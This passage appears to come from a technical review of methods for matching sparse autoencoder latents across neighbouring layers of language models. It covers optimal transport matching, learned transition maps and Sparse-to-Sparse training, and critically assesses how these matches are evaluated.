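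They also recomputed the correlations on 100 million tokens, and the scores changed by only 0.0002 on average. Scores could still have changed a lot for the few pairs of rare latents that matter here, because the average covers every pair with a score, and most of those scores are near 0 in both samples.

### Matching by optimal transport

All four measures require the latents to be active on exactly the same tokens. If one latent is most active on "panic" and the other on the word that follows it, they may never be active together, in which case every count-based score is 0. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) relaxes this requirement by comparing how similar the tokens that activate one latent are to those that activate the other. It matches latent $i$ in layer A with a latent in layer B as follows.

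1. For each latent, find the $K$ tokens on which it is most active. In the main experiments $K$ is 500, from a sample of 128,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 1.28 million for Gemma 2 2B.
2. Give each of these tokens a weight proportional to the latent's activation there, $w_t = a_t / \sum_s a_s$, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Represent each token by the model's activation vector $z_t$ at that position in layer A. This vector also carries information about the preceding text, so it stands for the token in its context. For latents of layer B, the activations in step 2 come from layer B, but the vectors still come from layer A. Every context is then a point in the same space.
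4. Measure how far apart the two weighted sets of points are, and match $i$ with the latent in layer B for which the distance is smallest.

The distance in step 4 is the Wasserstein distance. Think of the weights as heaps of earth at the points of the first set, which have to be rearranged into the heaps of the second. Moving an amount of earth costs the amount times the distance, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to do the whole job:

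$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, \lVert z_p - z_q \rVert, \qquad \sum_q \pi_{pq} = w_p, \quad \sum_p \pi_{pq} = v_q .$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount moved from context $p$ of latent $i$ to context $q$ of latent $j$, and $w$ and $v$ are the weights on the two latents' contexts. The constraints require that the amounts leaving each context of latent $i$ add up to its weight, and that the amounts arriving at each context of latent $j$ add up to its weight.

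Cao and colleagues solve a separate transport problem for each pair of latents. One latent's match therefore doesn't restrict another's, unlike when weight moves between whole dictionaries, and any number of latents in layer A can have the same match. In their tests layer A is always the later layer, so this is a form of backward nearest-neighbour matching.

### An example with two contexts

Let each latent have only two contexts, in a space with two dimensions. Latent $i$ in layer A has activation 6 at the point (0, 0) and 2 at (3, 0), so its weights are 0.75 and 0.25. There are two candidates in layer B:

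- Latent $j$ has activation 5 at (0, 0) and 5 at (3, 4), so both weights are 0.5. The point (0, 0) is the same token as for latent $i$.
- Latent $k$ has activation 3 at (0, 1) and 1 at (3, 1), so its weights are 0.75 and 0.25. It shares no tokens with latent $i$.

For latent $j$, the plan that minimizes total weight times distance leaves 0.5 of the weight at (0, 0). It moves the remaining 0.25 from (0, 0) to (3, 4), a distance of 5, and the 0.25 at (3, 0) to the same point, a distance of 4. The total is 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.25.

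For latent $k$, each heap moves a distance of 1 to the heap directly above it. The total weighted distance is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1, so the method matches $i$ with $k$. Jaccard similarity would favour $j$, which shares one of three tokens with $i$, over $k$, which shares none. The better choice depends on whether nearby points in layer A are similar in the way that matters for this feature.

### What the theorems guarantee

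The first of Cao and colleagues' results is that the overall scale of a latent's activations has no effect. If we multiply every activation of latent $i$ by some $\alpha > 0$, the same $K$ tokens come out on top, and

$$\frac{\alpha a_t}{\sum_s \alpha a_s} = \frac{a_t}{\sum_s a_s},$$

so the weights and all the distances stay the same. In the example, activations of 60 and 20 would give the same result as 6 and 2. This is useful because activations tend to be larger in layers with longer residual stream vectors. It isn't an advantage over the measures of Balcells and colleagues, however, since Pearson correlation and a cut-off relative to the maximum have the same property.

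The second result concerns the error from using a limited sample of text. Let $D(i,j)$ now stand for the distance we would get with unlimited text, and $\hat{D}(i,j)$ for the estimate. Let $j^*$ be the best match according to $D$. The margin $\Delta_i$ is its lead over the runner-up:

$$\Delta_i = \min_{j \neq j^*} \big[ D(i,j) - D(i,j^*) \big].$$

If no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon_i$, then

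$$\Delta_i > 2\varepsilon_i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \arg\min_j \hat{D}(i,j) = j^* .$$

The method finds the right match whenever the margin between the best match and its closest rival is more than twice the largest error. At worst, the error makes the best match look $\varepsilon_i$ too far away and a rival $\varepsilon_i$ too close, which narrows the margin by $2\varepsilon_i$. In the example, the margin is 2.25 − 1 = 1.25, so the method still picks $k$ as long as every error is below 0.625.

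A further theorem bounds these errors. With ordinary Euclidean distance as the cost, it reduces to a form of the triangle inequality. The estimated distance is then off by at most the distance between latent $i$'s estimated and true sets of contexts, plus the same quantity for latent $j$. A few wrong contexts therefore have little effect on the estimate unless they are far from the right ones.

The guarantee is hard to use because we know neither the true margin nor the true error. Cao and colleagues note that if the contexts vary in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ above 2, the error typically shrinks only as $T^{-1/d}$ for $T$ samples. Halving it then takes $2^d$ times as many samples, or about a thousand times as many for $d = 10$. More importantly, the theorem defines the "right" match as the one with the smallest distance given unlimited text. Only tests on real dictionaries can show whether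 that match represents the same feature. In Cao and colleagues' tests, a language model judged more of their matches to be similar than it did for decoder matching.

### Cost, data and blind spots

The table compares the work involved in matching two GPT-2 small dictionaries of 24,576 latents each.

| | Decoder vectors | Co-activation | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text needed | none | 10 million tokens | 128,000 tokens |
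| What the dictionaries must share | coordinate system | token positions | token positions |
| Calculations | 604 million inner products of 768 numbers | 604 million sets of running totals over all tokens | 604 million transport problems, or about 614,000 with a shortlist of 25 |

Cao and colleagues use a shortlist to keep the compute for optimal transport manageable. They average each latent's contexts into a single point, its centroid, and solve the transport problem only for the 25 latents in layer B with the nearest centroids. Their pseudocode uses 50 instead, where the number is described as arbitrary. They also use the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast approximate solver. Even so, they tested the method on 100 latents for each pair of layers, not on whole dictionaries.

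The shortlist can leave out the best match, and the margin theorem doesn't cover that case. With Euclidean cost, we can avoid this because the distance between two centroids is never greater than the Wasserstein distance. For example, once we find a candidate at Wasserstein distance 1, we can discard every latent whose centroid is more than 1 away and check only the rest.

Comparing activations takes extra work, but it can expose poor matches that look good when only decoder vectors are compared. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE can learn a decoder vector in the correct direction while the corresponding encoder almost never activates the latent, because other latents rank higher in the TopK selection. Decoder cosine would rate such a latent as a good match, but its co-activation scores would be low.

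*Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports a related problem with tracking one SAE's latents through training. Decoder matching gave an average cosine of 0.895 even between the random starting point and the finished dictionary, so a high score was weak evidence that a latent still had the same function. The paper instead matched latents by their activations, using the Hungarian algorithm. This is a special case because all the checkpoints come from the same starting weights, but neighbouring dictionaries in Gemma Scope also share a random initialization.

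The scores from activity-based methods depend on the text, so a latent for Python code will look dead in a sample of novels. These methods also compare latents at the same token position, so if an attention block copies information from one word to a later one, the feature may look new at the second position. Optimal transport is further limited because it uses only the strongest activations. If a latent is active on 50,000 tokens, the top 500 are only 1% of them, and two latents that agree on those 500 might differ on all the rest.

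The most serious problem is that different features can be active on the same tokens. Suppose an early latent responds to the word "Dallas" and a later one represents the fact that the city is in Texas. In a text where Dallas is the only Texan city, the two could be active on exactly the same tokens, and every method in this section would match them. Optimal transport doesn't help, because the distance between identical contexts is zero. Comparing decoder vectors might distinguish the two, if the model represents the fact and the word in different directions. But the cosine would also be low if the model had kept a single feature and rotated it, so separating the two cases requires knowing something about how directions change from one layer to the next.

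## Can the map from one layer's features to the next be learned?

Instead of scoring pairs of latents by a fixed rule, one can look for a map that predicts the next layer's latent activations from the current layer's. Write $z_t$ for the list of latent activations at layer $t$ on one token. A transition matrix $T$ turns this list into a prediction for the next layer:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = T z_t .$$

$T$ has a column for each latent in layer $t$ and a row for each latent in layer $t+1$. The entry $T_{ji}$ is the activation that latent $j$ receives for each unit of activation in latent $i$.

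The matches described so far are matrices of this kind with entries of 0 or 1. A one-to-one matching has a single 1 in each row and column, so $T$ is a permutation matrix. Forward nearest-neighbour matching has a single 1 in each column, but a row can have several 1s or none.

If the entries can take any value, an entry of 1.3 can represent a feature that grows stronger, and several entries in one row can represent a merger. Splits are harder to represent. Suppose a latent with activation 1 continues as one of two later latents, each half the time. With this latent alone, the best $T$ can do is predict 0.5 for both successors every time, which leaves half of their squared activation unexplained. $T$ can do better only if other latents indicate which successor will be active.

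### A matrix between two SAEs makes a transcoder

To test a candidate for $T$, Laptev and colleagues encode the residual stream at layer $t$, apply $T$, and decode with the dictionary of layer $t+1$:

$$\hat h_{t+1} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{t+1}\, T f_t(h_t) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{t+1} .$$

The result is a transcoder, a network that takes the model's activations at one point and predicts those at a later point through sparse latents. Most transcoders approximate a single MLP block, but this one covers a whole layer. Its explained variance provides a score for $T$ that doesn't require anyone to interpret the latents. The score is an imperfect test of individual matches, though, because matching a latent to the wrong partner barely lowers it if that partner's decoder vector points in a similar direction to the right one's. Like activity-based matching, $T$ misses information that attention brings in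 from other token positions.

Parameter folding, which rescales each latent by its threshold, matters more here than it did for finding matches. A plain permutation copies an activation of 8 in one layer as 8 in the next, even if the later latent typically has larger activations. With folded dictionaries, the map preserves the ratio of activation to threshold. In the original units, this replaces the 1 in $T$ with $\theta_j^{t+1}/\theta_i^t$. If the thresholds are 4 and 5, an activation of 8 becomes 10.

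### Candidates computed from the weights

Laptev and colleagues compared candidates for the map $T$ on layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They tried permutations, nearest-neighbour matches, and matrix products of the two dictionaries' weights in which they kept only the largest $k$ entries for each latent.

The decoder-decoder product, $(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{15})^\top W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{14}$, is the table of cosine similarities used for matching. Applying the whole table and then decoding would make vectors much too long. If the 16,384 decoder vectors of layer 15 were spread evenly over the 2,304 dimensions, every vector would be about $16{,}384/2{,}304 \approx 7$ times too long.

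The decoder-encoder product, $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{15} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{14}$, comes from work on transcoders. To see why it is a natural candidate, suppose that layer 15 left the residual stream unchanged and that the layer 14 dictionary reconstructed it perfectly. The input to the later latents, before any threshold, would then be

$$W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{15} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{15} = W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{15} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{14}\, z_{14} + \text{constant}.$$

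Each entry therefore measures how strongly a later latent's encoder responds to an earlier latent's decoder vector. In a real model, layer 15 changes the residual stream, but the product leaves that change out.

The simplest map, which links each latent to its nearest neighbour by decoder cosine with a 1 for the match and 0 elsewhere, explained the most variance. The decoder-decoder product with two entries per latent, after folding, explained less than this map but more than any permutation. Folding helped more when applying a permutation than when finding one.

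Laptev and colleagues computed every candidate for $T$ from the SAEs' weights and trained none of them, although one of their captions calls $T$ "learned". Their comparison therefore doesn't show how well a trained map would do. A $T$ fitted by least squares to minimise the same reconstruction error would do at least as well on the text used to fit it, because the fit could return any of these candidates. It is an open question whether the fitted $T$ would also do better on new text, and whether the ranking of the candidates holds beyond this one pair of layers.

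### Sparse-to-Sparse learning

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train dictionaries so that each layer's latents predict the next layer's. Their method, S2S, trains a new encoder and decoder for each layer, in two phases, rather than matching existing SAEs.

1. In the first phase, the encoder at layer $t$ keeps the 64 largest latents, and the decoder uses them to predict the residual stream one layer later. At the last layer, the target is the model's output probabilities.
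2. In the second phase, the encoder keeps only 32 latents and training runs backward from the last layer. Each layer learns to predict the latents of the layer after it, which has already finished training and stays frozen.

For a layer other than the last, the second-phase loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \left\lVert \mathrm{TopK}\!\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t+1}\hat h_{t+1} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t+1}\right) - z_{t+1} \right\rVert^2, \qquad \hat h_{t+1} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{t} z_t + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{t} .$$

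The prediction goes from latents to a residual stream vector and back to latents. This is the decoder-encoder product again, followed by a TopK step, but the decoder at layer $t$ now outputs the vector expected at layer $t+1$. A feature can therefore still be linked across the two layers when its direction changes.

Kaneko and colleagues compared S2S with seven alternatives on eight models, the largest being Gemma 2 2B. They trained every method on the same billion tokens. The table gives their results for GPT-2 Large. An end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the model's output, and the shared encoder uses the same encoder weights at every layer.

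| Method | Top-5 share | $R^2$ | Output KL | Ablation effect | Sentiment shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | 0.207 | 0.286 | 0.095 | 0.079 | 0.133 |
| SAE | 0.231 | 0.313 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.146 |
| TopK SAE | 0.272 | 0.335 | 0.081 | 0.112 | 0.162 |
| Transcoder | 0.295 | 0.361 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.155 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.327 | 0.345 | 0.049 | 0.191 | 0.174 |
| CLT | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.067 | 0.161 | 0.170 |
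| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.424 | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.178 |
| S2S | 0.545 | 0.600 | 0.046 | 0.229 | 0.197 |

The top-5 share is the fraction of a latent's total weight in the decoder-encoder product that goes to its five strongest successors. $R^2$ measures how well a linear map predicts the next layer's latent values before the TopK step. Both are close to what S2S is trained for, as Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge, so a high S2S score mainly confirms that the training worked. The top-5 share also suits some methods better than others. For instance, a CLT latent writes to the MLP outputs of many layers, and the product for one pair of layers captures only part of that.

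The other columns are more independent evidence. Output KL measures how much the model's output probabilities change when a method's reconstruction or prediction replaces the real vector, so lower is better. S2S has the lowest value even though it predicts the vector from the previous layer, while an ordinary SAE encodes the same vector it reconstructs. The ablation effect is the further change in output after removing the most active latents. Sentiment shift measures how much steering with the latents changes the sentiment of generated text, with the overall change in output held equal across methods. S2S led in 15 of 16 steering comparisons, which covered sentiment and truthfulness on all eight models. The exception was sentiment in Pythia-160M, where end-to-end SAEs did slightly better.

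The gain comes from the target used in the second phase, not from the extra training. Kaneko and colleagues ran a control with the same first phase and schedule, but kept the residual stream vector as the target in the second phase. The control's top-5 share was 0.314, against 0.545 for S2S. The order in which layers are trained also matters, since training forward from the first layer reduced the sentiment shift on GPT-2 Large from 0.197 to 0.174. S2S took 3.2 hours to train on that model, compared with 2.1 for SAEs and 6.2 for a CLT.

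It may be hard to use S2S to find where features stop, a drawback that these scores don't measure. The second phase rewards a layer's latents only for predicting the next layer's. A feature that ends at layer 7 is of little use for predicting layer 8, so the layer 7 dictionary may not represent it at all. Kaneko and colleagues note that the objective may suppress such features.

### Training the matrix on its own

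Few researchers seem to have trained $T$ between existing SAEs on neighbouring layers. A direct approach would be sparse regression, which minimises

$$\sum_{\text{tokens}} \lVert z_{t+1} - T z_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j,i} |T_{ji}| ,$$

where the second term pushes most entries to zero.

The $R^2$ scores in the table come close to this. For every method, including ordinary SAEs, Kaneko and colleagues fitted a linear map between adjacent layers' latent values on 100,000 tokens. But they penalised squared entries, which doesn't make the map sparse, and they discarded each block of the map after scoring it, so there are no links to inspect. Apart from the effect of the penalty, differences in $R^2$ also mostly reflect which directions the later encoder reads, rather than the choice of earlier dictionary. Before the TopK step, the latent values are a linear function of the residual stream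 vector, and with 16 latents per dimension they normally determine that vector completely, so a linear map from them can use the same information whichever dictionary they come from.

A separate control is more informative about training $T$ freely. Kaneko and colleagues replaced the decode-and-re-encode step of S2S with an unrestricted matrix from one layer's latents to the next, and trained it together with the earlier encoder. Averaged over the eight models, the matrix's top-5 share was 0.766, compared with 0.537 for S2S. But its $R^2$ was only 0.309, slightly below the 0.323 they got by assuming that the residual stream doesn't change, and its output KL was 0.185, compared with 0.048 for S2S. A matrix with a few strong links per latent can therefore look like a clean set of matches without predicting much. Because the earlier encoder changed during training, this isn't quite a test of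 matching existing dictionaries.

Other work has trained maps in related settings:

- **Different seeds at the same layer.** Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, wrote each decoder vector of one SAE as a sparse combination of another SAE's decoder vectors, and did the same for the encoders. The maps were fitted to weights, using pairs of SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Li then used them to translate a table of how strongly each layer 3 latent affects each layer 4 latent. They recovered 57% of the table's squared size, compared with 22% for one-to-one matching. Only 20% of decoder vectors needed just one counterpart.
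- **Shares of activation.** The optimal transport plan of Suvorikova and colleagues is also a many-to-many map, fitted to activations at a single location. In an idealised split, it gives each successor exactly its share of the original latent's squared activation.
- **Different models.** Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained a linear map plus a constant between the residual streams of two models and used it to carry SAE weights across. The same idea could work between layers. For Gemma 2 2B, such a map would have about 5 million entries, while $T$ has 268 million even for the smaller dictionaries.
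- **Starting from a neighbour.** Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned SAEs from those of nearby layers, which sped up training and often improved the result. This involves no $T$, but each latent starts out with the number of its counterpart. That number is only a provisional match, since training can change what a latent responds to.

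In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the two dictionaries together, as S2S does, but across a single MLP block. They penalised the derivatives of the output latents with respect to the input latents, so that each output latent would depend on few input latents. The relationship between individual latents was mostly linear. When they reduced an input latent by 1, the derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent for 97.7% of pairs. This suggests that a linear map is a reasonable approximation, at least within an MLP block.

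### Where a trained map can mislead

That result covers only latents that were already active. Li found that switching off one latent changed *which* latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, across five public pairs of TopK SAEs. Latents that became active or inactive accounted for most of the change in activation. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, Li predicted the change using the layer's exact derivatives on each token but kept the original set of active latents, and the median error was 74% of the true change. Choosing the top latents again after applying the predicted changes cut this to 12%. A fixed $T$ should therefore be followed by a selection step, which S2S includes but the transcoders of Laptev and colleagues do not. The problem was much smaller for a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose latents rise smoothly from zero.

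Chaining maps adds another source of error. When Li predicted the effect of a change two layers later by going through the middle layer's dictionary, the error was at least 88%, where predicting no change gives 100%. Keeping the prediction in the residual stream until the last layer reduced the error to 5%. The middle dictionary doesn't reconstruct its input perfectly, and the part it leaves out carries much of the effect.

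Regression also can't distinguish between latents that are always active together. If two earlier latents have equal activations on every token, then weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 all predict a later latent equally well. The penalty may favor one of these solutions, but that isn't evidence of which latent the model uses. The problem is worse for rare latents, because each row of $T$ has 16,384 entries for the smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries, and a latent that is active on a hundred tokens provides few examples for fitting them. Correlation can also produce a large entry between different features that are active on the same tokens, like "Dallas" and Texas in the earlier example.

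Even an accurate $T$ doesn't settle which features are the same, because its entries are matters of degree. In GPT-2 Large, Kaneko and colleagues followed one S2S latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", from layer 14 to layer 17. At each step, its strongest successor received only about 30% of the total weight. A latent for speech split into one for content and one for attribution, which received 22% and 18% of the weight. The researchers also had one language model describe 50 latents and their strongest successors, and another judge whether each pair of descriptions referred to the same concept. It judged that 72% of S2S pairs did, compared with 48% of end-to-end SAE pairs and 2% of random pairs. So even with S2S, which is trained for this purpose, the strongest link led to what the judge considered a different concept in more than a quarter of cases. Some of these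 mismatches may come from errors in the descriptions, but others could reflect real computation, where one feature helps produce another.

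## How well do the matching methods work?

Nobody has a list of the correct matches for a real language model, so researchers test their methods indirectly, in three ways that wrong matches can also pass. They ask a language model whether matched latents have similar written descriptions, count how often matched latents are active together, or use the matches to replace a layer of the model being studied and measure how much worse its predictions get. Balagansky and colleagues used all three tests on SAE Match, their one-to-one method, with Gemma 2 2B.

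### Comparing written descriptions

Neuronpedia has short descriptions of the Gemma Scope latents, written by GPT-4o. Balagansky and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, rate pairs of these descriptions as the same, maybe the same or different. They followed 100 chains of matched latents over 16 layers, which gave about 1,600 ratings per experiment. Each pair of layers got only about 100 ratings, so a result near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

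Folded matching, which rescales each latent by its activation threshold, got more "same" verdicts than unfolded matching. Even with folding, there were almost none in the early layers, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. In the three pairs of layers that Balagansky and colleagues examined, partners with more similar weights tended to get better verdicts, so the distance between partners' weights is at least a rough guide to match quality.

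It would be surprising if almost no features carried over between the first ten layers. Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame uneven L0 in the early dictionaries, but L0 only varies between 68 and 77 from layer 5 to layer 10, so it doesn't explain the poor verdicts there. They also suggest that early latents are harder to describe, and Balcells and colleagues found cases in GPT-2 small that support this. In one, a latent in layer 3 and another in layer 4 both respond to the letters "aur", and their activations have a correlation of 0.998. GPT-3.5 described the later latent correctly, but said the earlier one responds to names followed by a country or position. A judge that saw only the descriptions would probably call these latents different. Laptev and colleagues note that early latents often respond to spelling and other surface properties of words, so bad descriptions could account for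 much of the shortfall.

Descriptions can also make different latents look alike. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that a description based on a latent's strongest activations is often specific but misses the weaker ones, while a description based on the whole range can be too broad. Two latents may get matching descriptions because they share their strongest examples or because both descriptions are vague. The instructions given to GPT-4o mini were also lenient. The top rating required only that the two descriptions be about the same things, and a worked example gave that rating to a pair in which one description was about data labelling and the other about identifiers in structured formats.

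The results also depend on which model writes the descriptions. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) says that language models often contradict each other about the same latent. It treats agreement among three models as a sign that a description is reliable, but acknowledges that the models may share biases.

### Counting shared activations

In the second test, which doesn't depend on descriptions, Balagansky and colleagues estimated the probability that matched latents are active together. This score was also lower in the early layers but didn't fall to zero, which is further evidence that the descriptions are part of the problem there. Folding improved the score.

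SAE Match chooses its matches using only weights, so when matched features activate together, that is independent evidence that the matches are right. It would be much weaker evidence for a method that chose its matches by activation. For a similar reason, Kaneko and colleagues evaluate S2S mainly by steering and ablation rather than by its correspondence scores.

Even for SAE Match, the test can't distinguish features that are active on the same tokens, such as "Dallas" and Texas in the earlier example. Like sufficiency, it favours latents that are active on a large share of tokens.

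### Skipping a layer

If a layer changes little and the matches are right, the matches should be able to replace the layer. Balagansky and colleagues encoded the residual stream at one layer, gave each latent's activation to its partner, and decoded with the next layer's dictionary. They then ran the rest of the model on the result. They measured its explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)},$$

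and the increase in the model's loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Their text consisted of 100 extracts each from web pages, code and Wikipedia.

From about layer 10, replacing a layer in this way increased the loss only slightly. Balagansky and colleagues took this as evidence that matched latents have similar meanings, but one of their baselines makes that evidence less convincing. The baseline reconstructs the residual stream with the earlier layer's dictionary and passes the reconstruction on without any matching. Folded matching did worse than this baseline in the early layers and did as well only in later layers. In a separate test on layers 20 and 21, with dictionaries of five different sparsity levels, matching increased the loss more than the baseline did.

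The baseline does well because the residual stream changes little from one layer to the next, as Lawson and colleagues found when they compared whole activation vectors. Reconstructing as well as the baseline rules out very bad matches, since pairing latents at random would ruin the reconstruction, but it doesn't show that each latent is matched correctly.

In another experiment, Balagansky and colleagues used only matches with distances below a cut-off and kept the earlier layer's decoder vectors for all other latents. Explained variance was higher with a stricter cut-off, and they concluded that closer matches are better. But a stricter cut-off also replaces fewer vectors, and the strictest replaces none, so the improvement could come from making fewer replacements.

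Explained variance has a further problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a single direction often holds most of the variance in the residual stream, because a few dimensions take extremely large values at some tokens. Let $w$ be that direction's share of the variance. If a reconstruction gets this direction almost exactly right, then

$$\text{unexplained share of everything else} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w}.$$

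In the middle layer of GPT-2, $w$ is 0.97, so the error in everything else is about 33 times the reported error. For Gemma 2 2B, $w$ is 0.78 and the factor is about 4.5, so an explained variance of 90% would leave about 45% of the variance in everything else unexplained. The layer-skipping results may be less affected, because Balagansky and colleagues excluded the first token, where these extreme values often occur.

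### The 2026 comparison

Cao and colleagues compared their optimal transport method with matching by decoder vectors. For each pair of layers, they sampled 100 latents in the later layer and used each method to match them to latents in the earlier layer. The language model gpt-oss-120b wrote a caption for each latent from the text that activated it most strongly, then judged from the captions whether the two latents in each match were similar. The table gives the percentage of matches that the model judged similar, averaged over five runs.

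| Layers | Optimal transport | Cosine | SAE Match | Cosine, chained | SAE Match, chained | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 to 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | – | – | 8.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 to 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2, 0 to 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 to 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | – | – | 27.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 to 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
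| Gemma 2 2B, 0 to 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 11.6 |

Cosine is the nearest-neighbour method of Laptev and colleagues. The chained versions match one layer at a time, while the other columns show direct matches between the two layers. Attribution patching uses gradients to find the earlier latent that contributes most to the later one, rather than one with the same meaning, so its low scores are expected.

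Optimal transport has the highest accuracy in every row, but for neighbouring layers of GPT-2 it beats cosine by only two latents in a hundred. Cao and colleagues report intervals of about ±2 points, which cover only the variation between runs of the judge. With a different sample of 100 latents, a score of 68% would typically move by almost 5 points. Using the same sample for every method makes the comparison more precise, but if optimal transport and cosine got different verdicts on only ten latents, optimal transport would need to win just six of them to lead by two. When Cao and colleagues reran optimal transport on the same latents for another experiment, it scored 72.2%, which differs from its first score by more than its lead over cosine.

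Cao and colleagues seem to have used SAE Match's distance between folded decoder vectors in a nearest-neighbour search, without requiring a one-to-one matching, so the SAE Match column probably doesn't show how well the method that Balagansky and colleagues proposed works. The squared lengths of the vectors add the same total to every one-to-one matching, but they can change the result of a nearest-neighbour search. For example, suppose a latent's folded vector has length 4. A candidate with length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 is at a squared distance of 16 + 25 − 24 = 17. An unrelated candidate with length 0.5 and a cosine of 0 is at 16 + 0.25 = 16.25, so the search returns the unrelated one. This may partly explain why SAE Match did worse than cosine between neighbouring layers.

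### Why the gap is so large on Gemma

The 38-point gap between optimal transport and cosine for Gemma's layers 12 and 13 is too large to be sampling error. But the two models' dictionaries cover different activations. Cao and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-2's residual stream, and for Gemma they used Gemma Scope's dictionaries of MLP outputs.

An MLP output is only what one block adds to the residual stream. If the block in layer 12 writes a feature, the stream carries it forward and the block in layer 13 doesn't need to write it again, so many latents in the layer 13 dictionary may have no counterpart in layer 12 that writes in the same direction. Latents in the two layers can still respond to the same text, for example if one detects "panic" and the other adds a related fact. Optimal transport would match these two latents and cosine wouldn't. Whether that match is correct depends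 on whether a feature is defined by what activates it or by what it writes. The low scores for cosine and SAE Match on Gemma are therefore weak evidence about how these methods perform on the residual stream, where Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match.

The captions probably favour optimal transport too. It matches latents whose strongest activations occur in similar contexts, and the judge reads captions based on the strongest activations. Two of Cao and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the use of activating text matters more than the transport calculation:

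- With only one token per latent, where there is nothing to transport, the method still scored 37.6% on Gemma's layers 12 and 13, against 20.4% for cosine.
- With each latent's contexts averaged into a single point, it scored 55.2% on the same layers, against 58.6% for the full method. For layers 12 and 25 the averaged version did better, with 39.6% against 33.6%.

Cao and colleagues also ran a test without captions. They recorded how latents in one Gemma MLP dictionary responded to single-digit additions such as 3 + 5. Ten volunteers then rated each method's matches for 100 latents without knowing which method had produced each match. The volunteers clearly preferred the optimal transport matches. However, they too were comparing activation patterns, and all the latents came from the same layer, so the result is weak evidence about matching across layers.

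Loss and explained variance don't depend on captions, but they differ little between the methods. For GPT-2's layers 5 and 6, explained variance was between 0.9863 and 0.9867 for all four methods, including attribution patching, which had an accuracy of 8.6%. Even if one direction held 97% of the variance here too, the methods would differ only slightly, leaving between 44% and 46% of the remaining variance unexplained. On Gemma's layers 12 and 13, cosine had a slightly lower loss than optimal transport, though it was about a third as accurate.

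One likely reason is that Cao and colleagues matched only 100 latents, so most of the dictionary was unchanged. Explained variance on Gemma was also higher for matches from layer 12 to layer 25 (about 0.91) than from layer 12 to layer 13 (about 0.72), even though matching across more layers is harder. The score therefore seems to depend mostly on how well the later layer's dictionary reconstructs its own input.

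### How errors compound along a chain

Even a small error rate per link can make a long chain unlikely to be entirely correct. If each link is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, all $n$ links are right with probability $p^n$.

| Chance that a link is right | 5 links | 10 links | 25 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 7% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 28% |
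| 99% | 95% | 90% | 78% |

If links are 80% accurate, a chain of ten has two wrong links on average, and only 11% of these chains have none. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a chain through the whole model has 25 links. For half of these longer chains to be entirely correct, each link would have to be about 97% accurate, far above anything in Cao and colleagues' results.

The GPT-2 figures allow a rough check. Going from layer 5 to layer 11 takes six links. If every link were as accurate as cosine matching between layers 5 and 6, we would expect $0.662^6$, or 8.4% of chains, to be right, and the judge accepted 7.8%. For SAE Match the same calculation gives 3.0%, but the judge accepted 6.8%. Over the eleven links from layer 0 to layer 11, the formula gives about 1% for cosine and less for SAE Match, but the judge accepted 5.4% and 6.0%. At such low levels the judge's errors matter, because it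 will accept some wrong matches.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent. Some features, such as one for a particular word, may be easy to match in every layer, while others are hard throughout. Suppose links are right 99% of the time for half of all features and 61% of the time for the other half. The average is still 80%, but about 46% of ten-link chains are now entirely right, almost all of them for the easy features. A graph may thus contain many reliable long chains even if its average accuracy is modest, but it is hard to know which ones they are.

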